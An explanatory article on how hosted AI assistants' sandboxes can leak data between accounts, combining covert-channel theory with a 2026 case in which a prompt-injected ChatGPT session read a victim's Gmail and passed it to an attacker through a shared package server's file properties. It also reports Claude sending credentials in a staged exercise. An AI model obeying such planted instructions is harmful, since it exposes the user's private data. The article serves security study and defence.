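# Data leaks between user accounts through sandbox flaws in hosted AI assistants

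## How hosted assistants keep one user's session apart from another's

A hosted AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a service in which a language model on the provider's computers answers users' messages over the internet. ChatGPT has been able to run code since 2023, and its competitors have followed. When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a short program, a computer in a data centre runs it, and the user receives the chart. The provider runs programs for a very large number of users on the same equipment and cannot know in advance what any of them will do. It therefore runs them in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep the code inside from reaching other users or the network.

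A sandbox still runs on a physical machine, may fetch software libraries from a server, and has to send its results somewhere. If two customers' sandboxes can reach the same machine or server, data may pass through it from one customer to the other. In September 2026 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, published a demonstration of such a path between ChatGPT accounts.

### One request, from message to reply

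An account identifies one customer, and no other account should be able to reach that customer's data. A person who signs up for ChatGPT with an email address has an account. A session is one conversation together with its files, its sandbox and the tools available in it. Someone who asks about a spreadsheet in one chat and a holiday in another has two sessions in a single account.

The message about the spreadsheet first reaches the provider's web servers, which check the login and gather the uploaded file and the earlier part of the conversation. That content belongs to one account, but the databases and caches (fast temporary stores that reduce database lookups) hold records for all customers together. Only correct software ensures that each request gets the right records.

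Next the text goes to a model server. Every user of a given model gets the same trained network, and providers commonly process requests from many customers together on the same chips because that is cheaper. Some also store the intermediate results from text the model has already processed and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. The text of each request is private to the account, but these stored results may be shared between accounts, as the hardware is.

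The model can only produce output. When a calculation would help, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives it an input, such as a command to run. Ordinary software at the provider carries out the request. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the usual loop, in which Anthropic's servers run every command and return the result to the model within the same request. The model then issues another command or writes its answer. Other tool calls go to the web or to a connector, a link that lets the assistant use one of the user's other services, such as searching their mailbox through Gmail. A connector's access belongs only to that user's account.

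The sandboxes that run code are of two main kinds, containers and microVMs. A container shares the host machine's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, with other containers. ChatGPT's data-analysis feature uses containers. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that the feature launched a Docker container when a conversation needed to run code or take in a file. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which isolates it more strongly than a container. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* describes a service that also uses virtual machines for isolation, with Microsoft's Hyper-V software enforcing a separate boundary around each session.

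The distinction is less clear in real products, and the word "container" in a provider's documentation does not establish what separates two customers. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that claude.ai runs code in a container under gVisor, software that handles much of what the container would otherwise request from the host's kernel. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide for developers defines its "container" as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", whereas Park, working from inside ChatGPT, inferred ordinary Docker containers managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers in bulk. The developer tool and ChatGPT are different products, so both descriptions may be right.

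The files in the sandbox belong to the session. OpenAI's developer tool automatically copies any file in the model's input into the container, and OpenAI discards the container's data after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic's developer tool starts a new container for each request unless the developer asks for an earlier one by its identifier. It saves a container that has been idle for about five minutes and can restore it for up to 30 days.

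Outside the sandbox, many accounts share the host machine, including its processors, memory and disks. They may also share services, which are internal systems that the sandboxes of different accounts can all reach. Providers differ in what they let sandboxes reach. Anthropic gives its developer containers no internet access and no means of installing anything, so code there can use only the libraries already present. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that ChatGPT's containers could not make outbound requests, yet the standard installers for Python and JavaScript libraries worked. Settings inside the container pointed the installers to an internal OpenAI address, with the username "reader" and a password already filled in. The names of other settings referred to Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and distributes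 software. OpenAI's internal system is a package service, meaning a shared service that supplies software libraries to sandboxes with no internet access. In the hosted sandboxes that OpenAI offers to developers of agents, outbound access is on by default, and the developer can switch it off or restrict it to a list of at most 100 named hosts.

The name resolver is easier to overlook. It translates a name such as example.com into the numeric address that computers use, and much ordinary software stops working without it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that ChatGPT's containers could still use the resolver even though every direct attempt to reach an outside host failed.

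In the setup Park examined, a small web server inside the sandbox received code and files from ChatGPT's main servers and sent back the results when the program finished. The model reads those results and writes the reply, and the conversation goes back into the databases that all accounts share.

### Four boundaries

The boundary between sandbox and internet limits where code can send data. If it fails, code can exfiltrate data, or send it to someone who has no right to it. Check Point Research did this by putting fragments of a conversation into the domain names that the container looked up, which carried the data to a server the researchers controlled. OpenAI completed its fix on February 20, 2026. Providers also have to watch the tools that access the web on the sandbox's behalf. ChatGPT had a tool that downloaded files into the container, and Willison tried to make it fetch an address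 with extra text attached, an obvious way to smuggle data out. The tool blocked the request because that address had not appeared earlier in the conversation.

Code that breaks out of a sandbox into the host may threaten every other sandbox on the machine. Partial openings to the host are common and often deliberate. Rubrik Zero Labs, a security research group, listed the file systems in the sandbox of Microsoft 365 Copilot and found that the working folder and two network configuration files were on the host's disk, not in the container's own layer. This is not an escape, but it gives researchers a place to look for one. A weakness in the boundary between sandbox and host can also undo the network boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), on the sandbox for its programming assistant Claude Code, argues that a hijacked assistant could send out the secret keys it can read if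 there were no network isolation, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file isolation.

Two sessions of the same user also need separating, even though the data has one owner, because sessions can involve outsiders. A GPT is a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and offer to others, and Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* report showed that all the GPTs a person used ran in one container. If someone analysed a personal finance file in ChatGPT and then opened a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the file. OpenAI addressed the flaw in May 2024. The flaw did not affect the separation between accounts, because each user had a separate container throughout. Anthropic separates containers for its developer tool by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's organisation, so a developer who serves many people from one workspace has to keep track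 of which container belongs to whom.

The boundary between accounts protects unrelated users from one another. For claude.ai, Anthropic names two things to protect: its own infrastructure and "each tenant from one another". This boundary can fail even when the other three hold. Two sandboxes may have no internet access, no control over the host and no shared session, yet still connect to the same package service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, OpenAI had set up its internal Artifactory server so that containers could install software without direct internet access. This strengthened the boundary between the containers and the internet but created a weak point in the one between accounts.

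### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

Data can leak between accounts even when no attacker or sandbox is involved. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, which it used to cache user information.

OpenAI's servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused each connection for successive requests. A server put each request into one queue and took the response from another. If a request was canceled after it entered the first queue but before its response left the second, the response stayed behind and went to the next request on that connection, even if that request came from a different user. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover data matched the type the server expected,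 and the server accepted another person's record as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that inadvertently caused a spike in cancellations.

Besides chat titles, the fault may have exposed the first messages of new conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI believed that other users actually saw the details of extremely few subscribers, because a viewer would have had to open a particular page or a misdirected email during those hours. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who requested it. Before that, the match had depended on responses leaving the queue in the right order.

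### Why an assistant raises the stakes

A bug like that one reveals whatever is in the queue at the time, but an attacker who can direct an assistant can choose what to reveal. The assistant works with the user's permissions, and the model connects parts of the session that the provider otherwise keeps apart. For example, it can read an email through a connector and then write the text into a file in the sandbox. Even a sandbox without network access may therefore end up holding the contents of a mailbox.

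Attackers usually direct someone else's assistant through prompt injection, which means placing text in the assistant's input that it follows as an instruction. For example, an email might contain a hidden line that tells the assistant to find the user's invoices and copy them elsewhere. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, an eSecurity Planet article, explains that this is hard to prevent because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together, and it must follow instructions to be useful. The article quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

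Training has made such attacks much less reliable. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. Neither figure covers cases in which the user passes on the attacker's text in good faith. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague and persuaded them to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt contained an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's model-level defences, which look for departures from what the user wants, had nothing to detect.

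Providers therefore try to limit what a misdirected assistant can do. When a GPT wants to send data to an outside service, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. This works only for transfers the system recognises, and the lookups in Check Point Research's attack did not trigger a request for approval. Another precaution is to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential, and a proxy outside it checks each operation on the user's code repository before attaching the real credential. An attacker then cannot steal the real credential, but an assistant under the attacker's influence can still do whatever the proxy allows. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should inherit its user's permissions or have its own identity.

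### Covert channels and side channels

A covert channel lets a cooperating sender and receiver pass data through something not intended for communication. For example, code in one account's sandbox changes a harmless setting on a shared server, and code in another account's sandbox reads it. The definition in the *covert channel* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires that neither party exceed its access rights. Such channels are therefore hard to police, because a permission check finds nothing wrong with either step. Attackers can steal data this way without the victim's cooperation by using prompt injection to turn the victim's own session into the sender.

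In a side channel, an observer reads leaked information from the outside, without the victim's cooperation. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry covers cryptographic devices, which leak secrets through their timing, power use or emissions, but the term is now used more broadly. IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks* describes a processor cache attack that matters for sandboxes. A program times its own memory accesses and learns something about another program on the same chip, even when the two run in separate virtual machines.

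Covert channels further divide into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value that the receiver reads, as in NIST's definition of a *covert storage channel*. For example, a file could be present for "one" and absent for "zero". In a timing channel, the sender changes when something happens and the receiver measures it. In NIST's definition of a *covert timing channel*, the sender varies its own use of a resource to change the response time the other party sees. For example, one sandbox floods a server with requests for a second, then pauses for a second, while another sandbox measures how slowly the server answers.

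Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, pointed out that some channels have aspects of both storage and timing channels. For example, if a package service keeps copies of recent downloads, the sender could fetch a library, which leaves a stored copy, and the receiver could detect that copy by timing its own download of the library.

Every channel has a capacity, the maximum rate at which it can carry information, measured in bits per second. At one bit per second, sending a page of a thousand eight-bit characters takes more than two hours, while sending a short password takes a minute or two.

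## What the theory of covert channels says about shared services

### The confinement problem

The study of covert channels began with a case much like a hosted assistant. A customer runs someone else's program on the customer's private data. Access controls can keep the program away from most files, but it needs some data to do its job, and it may pass that data back to the program's owner. Lampson (1973) named this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* and observed that a customer who gets wrong results can show them to someone, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. In a hosted assistant, the user is the customer, a session that follows injected instructions is the untrustworthy program, and the attacker is the program's owner.

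Lampson listed ways an untrustworthy program can leak data to its owner, beginning with obvious ones such as writing to a file in the owner's directory. The program may also encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner receives a copy. Two further examples, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, use nothing that looks like communication. The first relies on an operating system that does not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The untrustworthy program opens a file to signal "one" and leaves it closed to signal "zero", and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as clocks, so that the sender can detect when the receiver has read each bit. In the second example, the program varies how heavily it loads the machine, and the owner's program detects the changes in speed. Multicians,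 a website about the Multics operating system, includes a recollection of a similar demonstration, in which one process printed whatever someone typed into another, a little later and with an occasional stray X.

Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would certainly prevent leaks. Lampson thought this impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. His weaker rule lets a confined program call others that are themselves confined, or that the customer trusts. A package service cannot be confined, since its job is to answer every account. The provider therefore has to make it trustworthy, which for Lampson meant listing every path by which it could leak data and blocking each one. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list all the paths in even a moderately complex system.

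Some leakage paths, such as the load on the machine, are hard to remove. For these, the customer could specify in advance how the program's activity will look from outside, and the operating system could slow the program down or add dummy disk traffic to match. Lampson expected this to be inefficient, and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should limit the channel's capacity instead. Official guidance later adopted the capacity limit.

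### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what it means for a system not to leak information between groups of users. It models the system as a machine that holds a state, accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. A history is the sequence of all commands so far, each paired with the user who gave it. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from the history never changes what anyone in the second group sees.

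In symbols, let w be a history and let view(w, u) be what user u sees after it. Let purge(w, G) be the same history without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group H exactly when

view(w, u) = view(purge(w, G), u), for every history w and every user u in H.

A group of users is isolated if it does not interfere with the users outside it and they do not interfere with it. Strict separation between accounts means that every account is isolated. Goguen and Meseguer also allowed weaker policies, such as one that lets two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands.

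Suppose Ann and Ben have separate accounts, and their sandboxes use the same package service. A library there has the label "old". Ann changes the label to "new", and Ben then fetches the library and sees "new". Ann interferes with Ben because he would have seen "old" if her command were removed from the history.

One history is enough to prove a leak, but an analyst who wants to rule out leaks must cover every history, including those in which Ann's command affects Ben only after a long delay. Goguen and Meseguer later found a shortcut, which Gligor (1993) describes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. The analyst groups the machine's states into classes, so that Ben could never tell two states in the same class apart, now or afterwards, and then checks that no single command of Ann's moves the machine out of its class.

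The condition does not depend on intent. It fails whether Ann is helping Ben, an attacker has hijacked her session, or Ben is only watching her, so it covers side channels as well as covert ones. Its weakness is that it relies on the description of the output, which Goguen and Meseguer assumed contains everything the system reveals to its users. If an analyst records which library Ben received but not when it arrived, a service that delays the library because of something Ann did will pass the test.

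### The shared resource matrix

Engineers also need to know where to look. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, offered a procedure that one person can carry out with a table. He started from the fact that covert channels use things that nobody thinks of as containers for data, such as file locks and flags that mark a device as busy. (Lampson had counted the file lock as storage and kept the word "covert" for effects like system load. Kemmerer's wider usage is now the normal one.)

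Each row of the table is an attribute of a resource that several processes share, and each column is an operation. A file's size and its lock get separate rows because a process may be able to see one but not the other. The analyst writes R where the operation references the attribute, meaning that the operation's behaviour depends on the attribute, and M where the operation modifies it.

The analyst next adds indirect references. In Kemmerer's illustration, a login operation reads the password file and then sets a variable that records the active user. A second operation reads only that variable, but the variable might reveal something about the passwords, so the analyst adds an R for the password file in the second operation's column. The analyst repeats this until there are no more indirect references to add.

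Only rows with both an R and an M can hold a channel. The sender must be able to make a change that the receiver can detect, and the two need a way to start together and keep in step. For a timing channel, both also need a clock. The analyst then dismisses candidates where the parties are allowed to communicate openly, where the channel reveals nothing useful, or where the sender and receiver are the same process, and treats the rest as potential channels.

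A hypothetical package service has three operations, each of which begins with a login. "Fetch" returns a library and its label. "Set label" replaces the label. "Fail login" submits a wrong password, which causes the service to lock logins for everyone for 30 seconds. Requests that arrive during the lock wait until it ends and then go through normally.

| Attribute | Fetch | Set label | Fail login |
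|---|---|---|---|
| Library contents | R | | |
| Label | R | M | |
| Login lock | R | R | R, M |

There are no indirect references to add, because "fetch" already depends on everything that the other two operations read. No operation modifies the library contents, so that row can be ruled out. The label row has an M and an R. Ann can write a label at the start of each second and Ben can read it half a second later, which gives them a storage channel. The lock row gives them a timing channel. Ann can trigger the lock with a wrong password, and although Ben cannot read the lock directly, he can time his fetch and infer from a long wait that the lock was on.

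The second label depends on a design detail. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) defines a timing channel as one where the same response arrives at different times, and a storage channel as one where different responses take the same time. If the service replied immediately that logins were locked, the lockout would be a storage channel by this definition, and Ben would learn just as much. Gligor likewise sees no fundamental difference between the two kinds. But the distinction affects how easily an analyst finds a channel. A university lecture, *Detecting Covert Channels*, presents the simple table as a method for storage channels only. The lockout appears in the table because a stored value causes the delay. A delay from a busy processor appears only if the analyst treats response time as a shared attribute and gives it a row.

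If the provider gives sandboxes a read-only login, the "set label" column disappears and the label row keeps only its R, so the storage channel is gone. Withdrawing permissions cannot remove the lockout, because a sandbox that can reach the service needs no permission to send it a wrong password. Locking only the username that failed would not help either if all the sandboxes log in under the same one.

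### How much the two channels can carry

If Ann writes a 1,000-byte label every second, the service accepts any byte, and Ben reads each label before the next replaces it, the channel carries 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, per second. For the lockout, we assume that Ann sends one bit a minute, by failing a login for "one" and doing nothing for "zero", and that nobody else fails a login. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it takes 20 bits (the base-two logarithm of a million is just under 20). Text takes eight bits per character.

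| Message | Size in bits | Through the label | Through the lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 20 | one label | 20 minutes |
| 200-character summary | 1,600 | one label | about 27 hours |
| Document of 600,000 characters | 4.8 million | 10 minutes | about 9 years |

A better code would send the summary through the lockout faster. Lower-case letters and a space need five bits each, which cuts the sending time to about 17 hours. Ann could also vary when in each minute she triggers the lock. With eight starting moments four seconds apart, each lockout carries three bits, and the original 1,600 bits take about nine hours. Kemmerer calculated the same effect for two processes that take turns on a processor, where the sender signals by how long it keeps its turn. One bit per turn gave 998 bits per second and eight bits per turn gave 6,369, but with sixteen bits the turns became so long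 that the rate fell to 243. One bit a minute is therefore the rate of one simple code, and the channel's capacity is higher.

Noise reduces a channel's capacity. Moskowitz and Kang give the standard formula for capacity per use, which is the maximum of H(X) − H(X|Y) over all choices of how often the sender uses each symbol. H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's symbol before seeing the output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Without noise, H(X|Y) is zero, and a channel with two symbols carries one bit per use.

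In the lockout, a stranger who mistypes a password can turn Ann's "zero" into a "one", but nobody can turn a "one" into a "zero". *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) studies channels like this, in which noise affects only one of the two symbols. If strangers trigger the lock in one out of ten minutes that Ann leaves quiet, the formula gives a capacity of 0.76 bits a minute, and the summary takes at least 35 hours. If they trigger it in half of those minutes, the capacity is 0.32 bits a minute, and the summary takes about three and a half days.

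Noise slows a covert channel but does not close it. Lampson noted that a suitable code gets a message through as long as the sender has some effect on the system, however slight. According to Gligor, noise from other processes can cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%. He still told evaluators to assume no noise, because the reduction depends on how busy the machine is.

### Why a low rate protects less than it seems

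Millen (1987) connected the two strands of theory by showing that information flows in Goguen and Meseguer's model exactly when the corresponding channel has a capacity above zero. Moskowitz and Kang showed that low capacity does not make a channel safe. Their example is a channel that carries one bit per use without error, but the first use takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Over a long period the rate per tick falls to zero, yet the channel delivers its first four bits in 15 ticks. They argued that an evaluator should also consider how short a damaging message could be, which they called the small message criterion.

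*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a related distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out and systems that fail only if information keeps flowing out at a high enough rate. For the first kind, the survey rejects capacity as the measure of danger.

Earlier analysts could usually tell which kind of system they had by looking at the data. In one of Gligor's examples, a system has 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each and a channel of 10,000 bits per second. An attacker could take 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which Gligor considered a negligible threat. His other example is a 64-bit encryption key valid for an eight-hour working day. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a hundred thousand times slower than the first, could leak the key in under 11 minutes.

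A language model blurs this distinction because it can read the large collection and write the short message. The document in the table would take about nine years to pass through the lockout. If a hijacked assistant reads it first and sends only 200 characters naming the buyer, price and date of a planned takeover, the transfer takes 27 hours. The answer to a yes-or-no question takes one minute. Ordinary compression cannot shorten the document this much because it has to preserve all of the content, while the model can discard whatever the attacker does not need.

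An attacker gains little from a summary if they want the exact wording of a contract or don't know what to ask for, and the model may leave out the detail that mattered. But much of what people keep in a mailbox is valuable even in summary, and passwords and login codes are already short. A low transfer rate still protects bulk data such as source code or a customer database.

### The official thresholds

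The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), usually called the Orange Book, was the US Department of Defense's standard for judging secure computers. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives numerical guidelines for acceptable leakage. It classes a channel above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that leaks data as fast as a terminal prints it should not be called secure. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, administrators be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

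Gligor's companion guide, published by the National Computer Security Center, turns these figures into a procedure. Designers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, and slow those they cannot to 1 bit per second or less. They should audit any channel still above 0.1 bits per second and may ignore the rest. Gligor added that no specific policy justified the figures, and that the right limits depend on what information a system holds.

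The label channel is intolerable by these standards, at eighty times the "high" mark. The lockout channel carries about 0.017 bits per second, a sixth of the lowest rate worth auditing. A provider that followed the guide could therefore ignore the lockout channel, even though it can deliver a six-digit code in 20 minutes.

Gligor's own treatment of the encryption key suggests a better rule. He proposed a limit of 0.002 bits per second so that the key would expire before it had fully leaked. More generally, the limit is the size of the smallest valuable message divided by how long it stays valuable. This varies with the data, so no single threshold can suit a service whose users may upload anything. A 20-bit login code that expires after ten minutes gives a limit of 0.033 bits per second, and the lockout leaks too slowly to reveal it in time. For a 1,600-bit summary that stays sensitive for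 a month, the limit is about 0.0006 bits per second, and the lockout leaks 27 times too fast.

The Orange Book dealt with multilevel systems, in which information may legally flow from a lower level of secrecy to a higher one. A receiver at the lower level can therefore openly tell the sender that a bit has arrived. No information may legally flow between two accounts of a hosted assistant, so the sender and receiver must agree on timing beforehand or use a second covert channel for confirmations, which makes the attack somewhat harder. But attackers can also combine channels, which the Orange Book does not require evaluators to consider. If a service with a thousand libraries, and so a thousand labels, accepted changes to all of them every second, the rate would rise to eight million bits per second.

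The guidance on slowing and auditing channels applies better. Slowing a channel usually slows honest users too. A lockout of ten minutes instead of 30 seconds would cut the rate sharply, but every mistyped password would stop everyone's installations for ten minutes. Auditing looks more promising for the lockout, because sending 1,600 bits with equal numbers of ones and zeros leaves about 800 failed logins in the record. The label channel is harder to audit. Gligor warned that if a sender encrypts the data, an auditor cannot tell a message from noise.

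None of these thresholds matters much if the sandbox has an easier way to send data out. A hijacked session with open internet access, for example, can send the data directly to the attacker. Gligor likewise saw no sense in worrying about covert channels in systems that let programs pass on their users' data through ordinary requests. The rate of a channel between accounts becomes important when the provider has closed the direct routes.

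### Possible channels and usable ones

The methods produce both false alarms and missed channels. Gligor describes an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, in which an automated tool flagged 68 suspicious information flows, only 14 of which caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, all but one of them false. Those tools traced flows through formal specifications. Kemmerer's matrix depends more on the analyst's judgement, and he wrote that finding a workable scenario for a candidate channel takes "imagination and insight".

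Missed channels are the more serious error. Kemmerer did not claim that his method finds every channel, and its results depend on how the system is described. Gligor compared a matrix based on the manuals of the Xenix operating system with an automated analysis of Secure Xenix's source code. The analyst working from the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one of three variables and a third for another. Outside researchers studying a hosted assistant are in a similar position because they seldom see the provider's code.

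The invented service could have the same problem. If it keeps copies of recent downloads, "fetch" modifies the set of stored copies, which opens a mixed channel of the kind Wray described. The table above has no row for stored copies, so an analyst who relied on it would think that a read-only login left only the lockout channel and would miss this second one.

Even a correct matrix does not show whether anyone can use a channel. Kemmerer applied his method to the design of a secure network front end and found channels of up to 5,000 bits per second, though 20 was typical. He expected noise and interference to make the rates much lower in practice, and the designers blocked or slowed the channels before building the system. For the lockout to carry the contents of a mailbox, an attacker must get instructions into the victim's session, and the model must follow them. The sandbox must then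 keep running for hours, or the attacker must spread the message over several sessions. This also requires that nobody at the provider react to the failed logins. Only experiments on real systems can settle such questions. Check Point Research's experiments did so for ChatGPT accounts, and other researchers' timing measurements have done so for shared caches.

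## The 2026 demonstration of a channel between ChatGPT accounts

On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research (2026) published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a study of ChatGPT by its researcher Alexey Bukhteyev. He found that code running for one ChatGPT account could leave data on OpenAI's package service and code running for another account could retrieve it. In his demonstration, a victim's session read email from a connected Gmail account and passed it to an attacker's session through the package service. OpenAI has since retired the server involved.

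The channel that Bukhteyev found worked in almost the same way as the invented example, in which Ben could use his own account to read Ann's label on a library.

### Why every sandbox could reach one server

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's containers to have no internet access, as Check Point Research noted in its earlier study of leaks through the name resolver, so they could not download libraries directly from public collections. They could reach an internal Artifactory server, which IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* describes as a controlled intermediary for distributing packages. The containers could not connect to each other, but all of them could connect to this server. A shared server could download a popular library once and keep a copy for everybody, and since the libraries were public, customers had no reason to hide them from each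 other. The danger came from the material that customers could add to the server.

Artifactory lets users attach properties to the files and folders it stores. A property is a name paired with a value, and a software team might use one to record that a library has passed a security review. According to TechRadar, the value could be text or binary, so a property could hold almost any data that fit.

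OpenAI supplied each container with the login it needed to download libraries. IlSoftware.it explains that this login could also change certain properties. A server can let users read a file without letting them annotate it. Willison had earlier found the username "reader" in the settings of ChatGPT's containers. If Bukhteyev's containers used the same login, it could do more than its name suggested. An attacker did not have to steal a password or gain higher privileges, because every sandbox already had the login for downloading libraries.

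### The test with two accounts

To test the separation between accounts, the researchers used one account to write a test property on a file in Artifactory's cache. They then requested the same file's properties from a second account and got the value back. TechRadar quotes their report that the value was readable "moments later".

By Goguen and Meseguer's definition, this one result proves that the accounts were not isolated. The test needs no victim and no prompt injection, so the result does not depend on how easily an attacker can mislead ChatGPT.

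A single property could hold only a limited amount of data, so the researchers split larger data into pieces and reassembled them on the other side. The limit slowed transfers but didn't cap their total size. Check Point Research compared the properties to a shared clipboard, and IlSoftware.it compared them to a mailbox. The mailbox is the better comparison in one respect, because the data waits there until someone collects it. Sandboxes often last only minutes, and two that belong to strangers may never run at the same time, but the channel didn't require them to. An attacker could leave a message before the victim had opened a chat and return for the answer later, as long as the server still held the file and nobody had overwritten the property.

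The channel also ran in both directions, as Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out. One property could carry messages to the victim's session and another could carry the replies. A reply confirmed that the message had arrived, so the two sides did not have to agree on timing in advance. Noise was unlikely to be a problem, since a stranger would have had no reason to write to the same property of the same file.

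Any container could read what any other had written to the clipboard. This was a drawback for an attacker, because a third customer who knew where to look could also have read the stolen email unless the attacker encrypted it.

### A task hidden behind an ordinary question

An attacker with two accounts can use such a channel only to move their own data between them. To steal a victim's data, the attacker needs the victim's session to write it to the server, which Check Point Research arranged through prompt injection.

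eSecurity Planet describes the sequence. The attacker first gets an instruction into the victim's session, telling ChatGPT to check the package service for a task. From a separate account, the attacker writes the task into a property. The victim then sends an ordinary message. While preparing its answer, ChatGPT retrieves the task, carries it out with the tools available in that session and writes the result back to the package service, where the attacker's session collects it. In the demonstration the task was to fetch email data from the victim's Gmail, and all of this took place within a single turn of the conversation.

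The container had no route to Gmail, but the model read the mail through the connector and passed the text into the container, which could reach the package service. The boundary between the sandbox and the internet therefore held. The safeguards that Check Point Research described in its earlier study, such as a rule that stops web searches from carrying private chat content in their query strings, deal with data leaving ChatGPT. In this attack the data went from one ChatGPT account to another, and the attacker needed no server of their own.

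The planted instruction told ChatGPT where to look for a task but did not have to contain the task. Leaving out any mention of email would make the instruction look less suspicious to a person or an automated filter. The attacker could also decide later what to ask for, read the first result and make a follow-up request. Check Point Research therefore calls its discovery a "command channel". However, each new task had to wait for the victim's next message, because the session did its hidden work while answering the victim.

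Check Point Research named the attack the "coerced insider", comparing ChatGPT to an employee with legitimate access whom an outsider manipulates. The attack relied both on misleading the model and on a vulnerability in the usual sense, since every account could read and write the properties it used. TechRadar's explanation of the name, that the attack persuades the agent instead of abusing a vulnerability, is therefore only partly right. OpenAI closed the channel by retiring a server, without having to make ChatGPT harder to mislead.

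### What the victim could see

The victim saw a normal answer to their question. ChatGPT wrote the stolen data to the package service, so none of it appeared in the chat. The only visible sign was a small label next to the answer that read "Talked to Gmail", and according to Mynavi News it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* also describes the label as the only indication.

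How much the label helped would have depended on the user's question. Someone who had asked for a recipe might well wonder why ChatGPT had consulted their mailbox, but someone who had asked about a flight confirmation would expect the label. In both cases, the label showed only that ChatGPT had used Gmail, not that the contents had gone to another account.

eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app performs an action. With this setting on, the victim would have seen a request to open Gmail in the middle of a conversation about recipes and could have stopped the attack. The setting was presumably not in force on the victim's account in the demonstration, since the label appeared too late to prevent anything. It would have been less useful to the person asking about a flight, who would probably have approved the request.

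### What the attacker needed first

Before an attacker could read a victim's Gmail, the attacker's instruction had to reach the victim's ChatGPT session, and Check Point Research named three ways this could happen. IlSoftware.it stresses that an attacker therefore could not pick an account at random and read its owner's email.

The victim could paste the instruction without noticing it, since people often copy prompts from websites and colleagues, and a long prompt can include a line that the reader skips. This helps the attacker because the instruction arrives as the user's own message, as it did in Anthropic's internal exercise with a pasted prompt.

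The victim could also open a shared conversation. ChatGPT lets a user publish a chat as a link, and anyone who opens the link can continue the chat. ChatGPT then works from the earlier messages, including any instructions in them, even if the new user has not read them. The hidden task began only when the victim sent a message.

The third route was a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration, which its users do not normally see. A popular GPT could have reached everyone who tried it, while an attacker using shared links or pasted prompts has to reach victims one at a time.

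All three routes require the victim to do something ordinary. ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025, began with a hostile email. According to eSecurity Planet, the email contained instructions that took effect when ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read the inbox at the user's request. An email might also have started the cross-account attack, since ChatGPT can read mail through a connector, but it is not one of Check Point Research's three routes. The email would also have had to get past a model trained to be wary of instructions in material from outsiders.

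Even after the instruction arrived, the attacker could take only data the session could access. Gulf News' *ChatGPT security flaw raises concerns over private data* notes that a person who had connected neither email nor files had less data at risk. The Gmail theft worked only if the victim had connected Gmail with permissions that let ChatGPT read messages, and if the model followed the hidden instruction.

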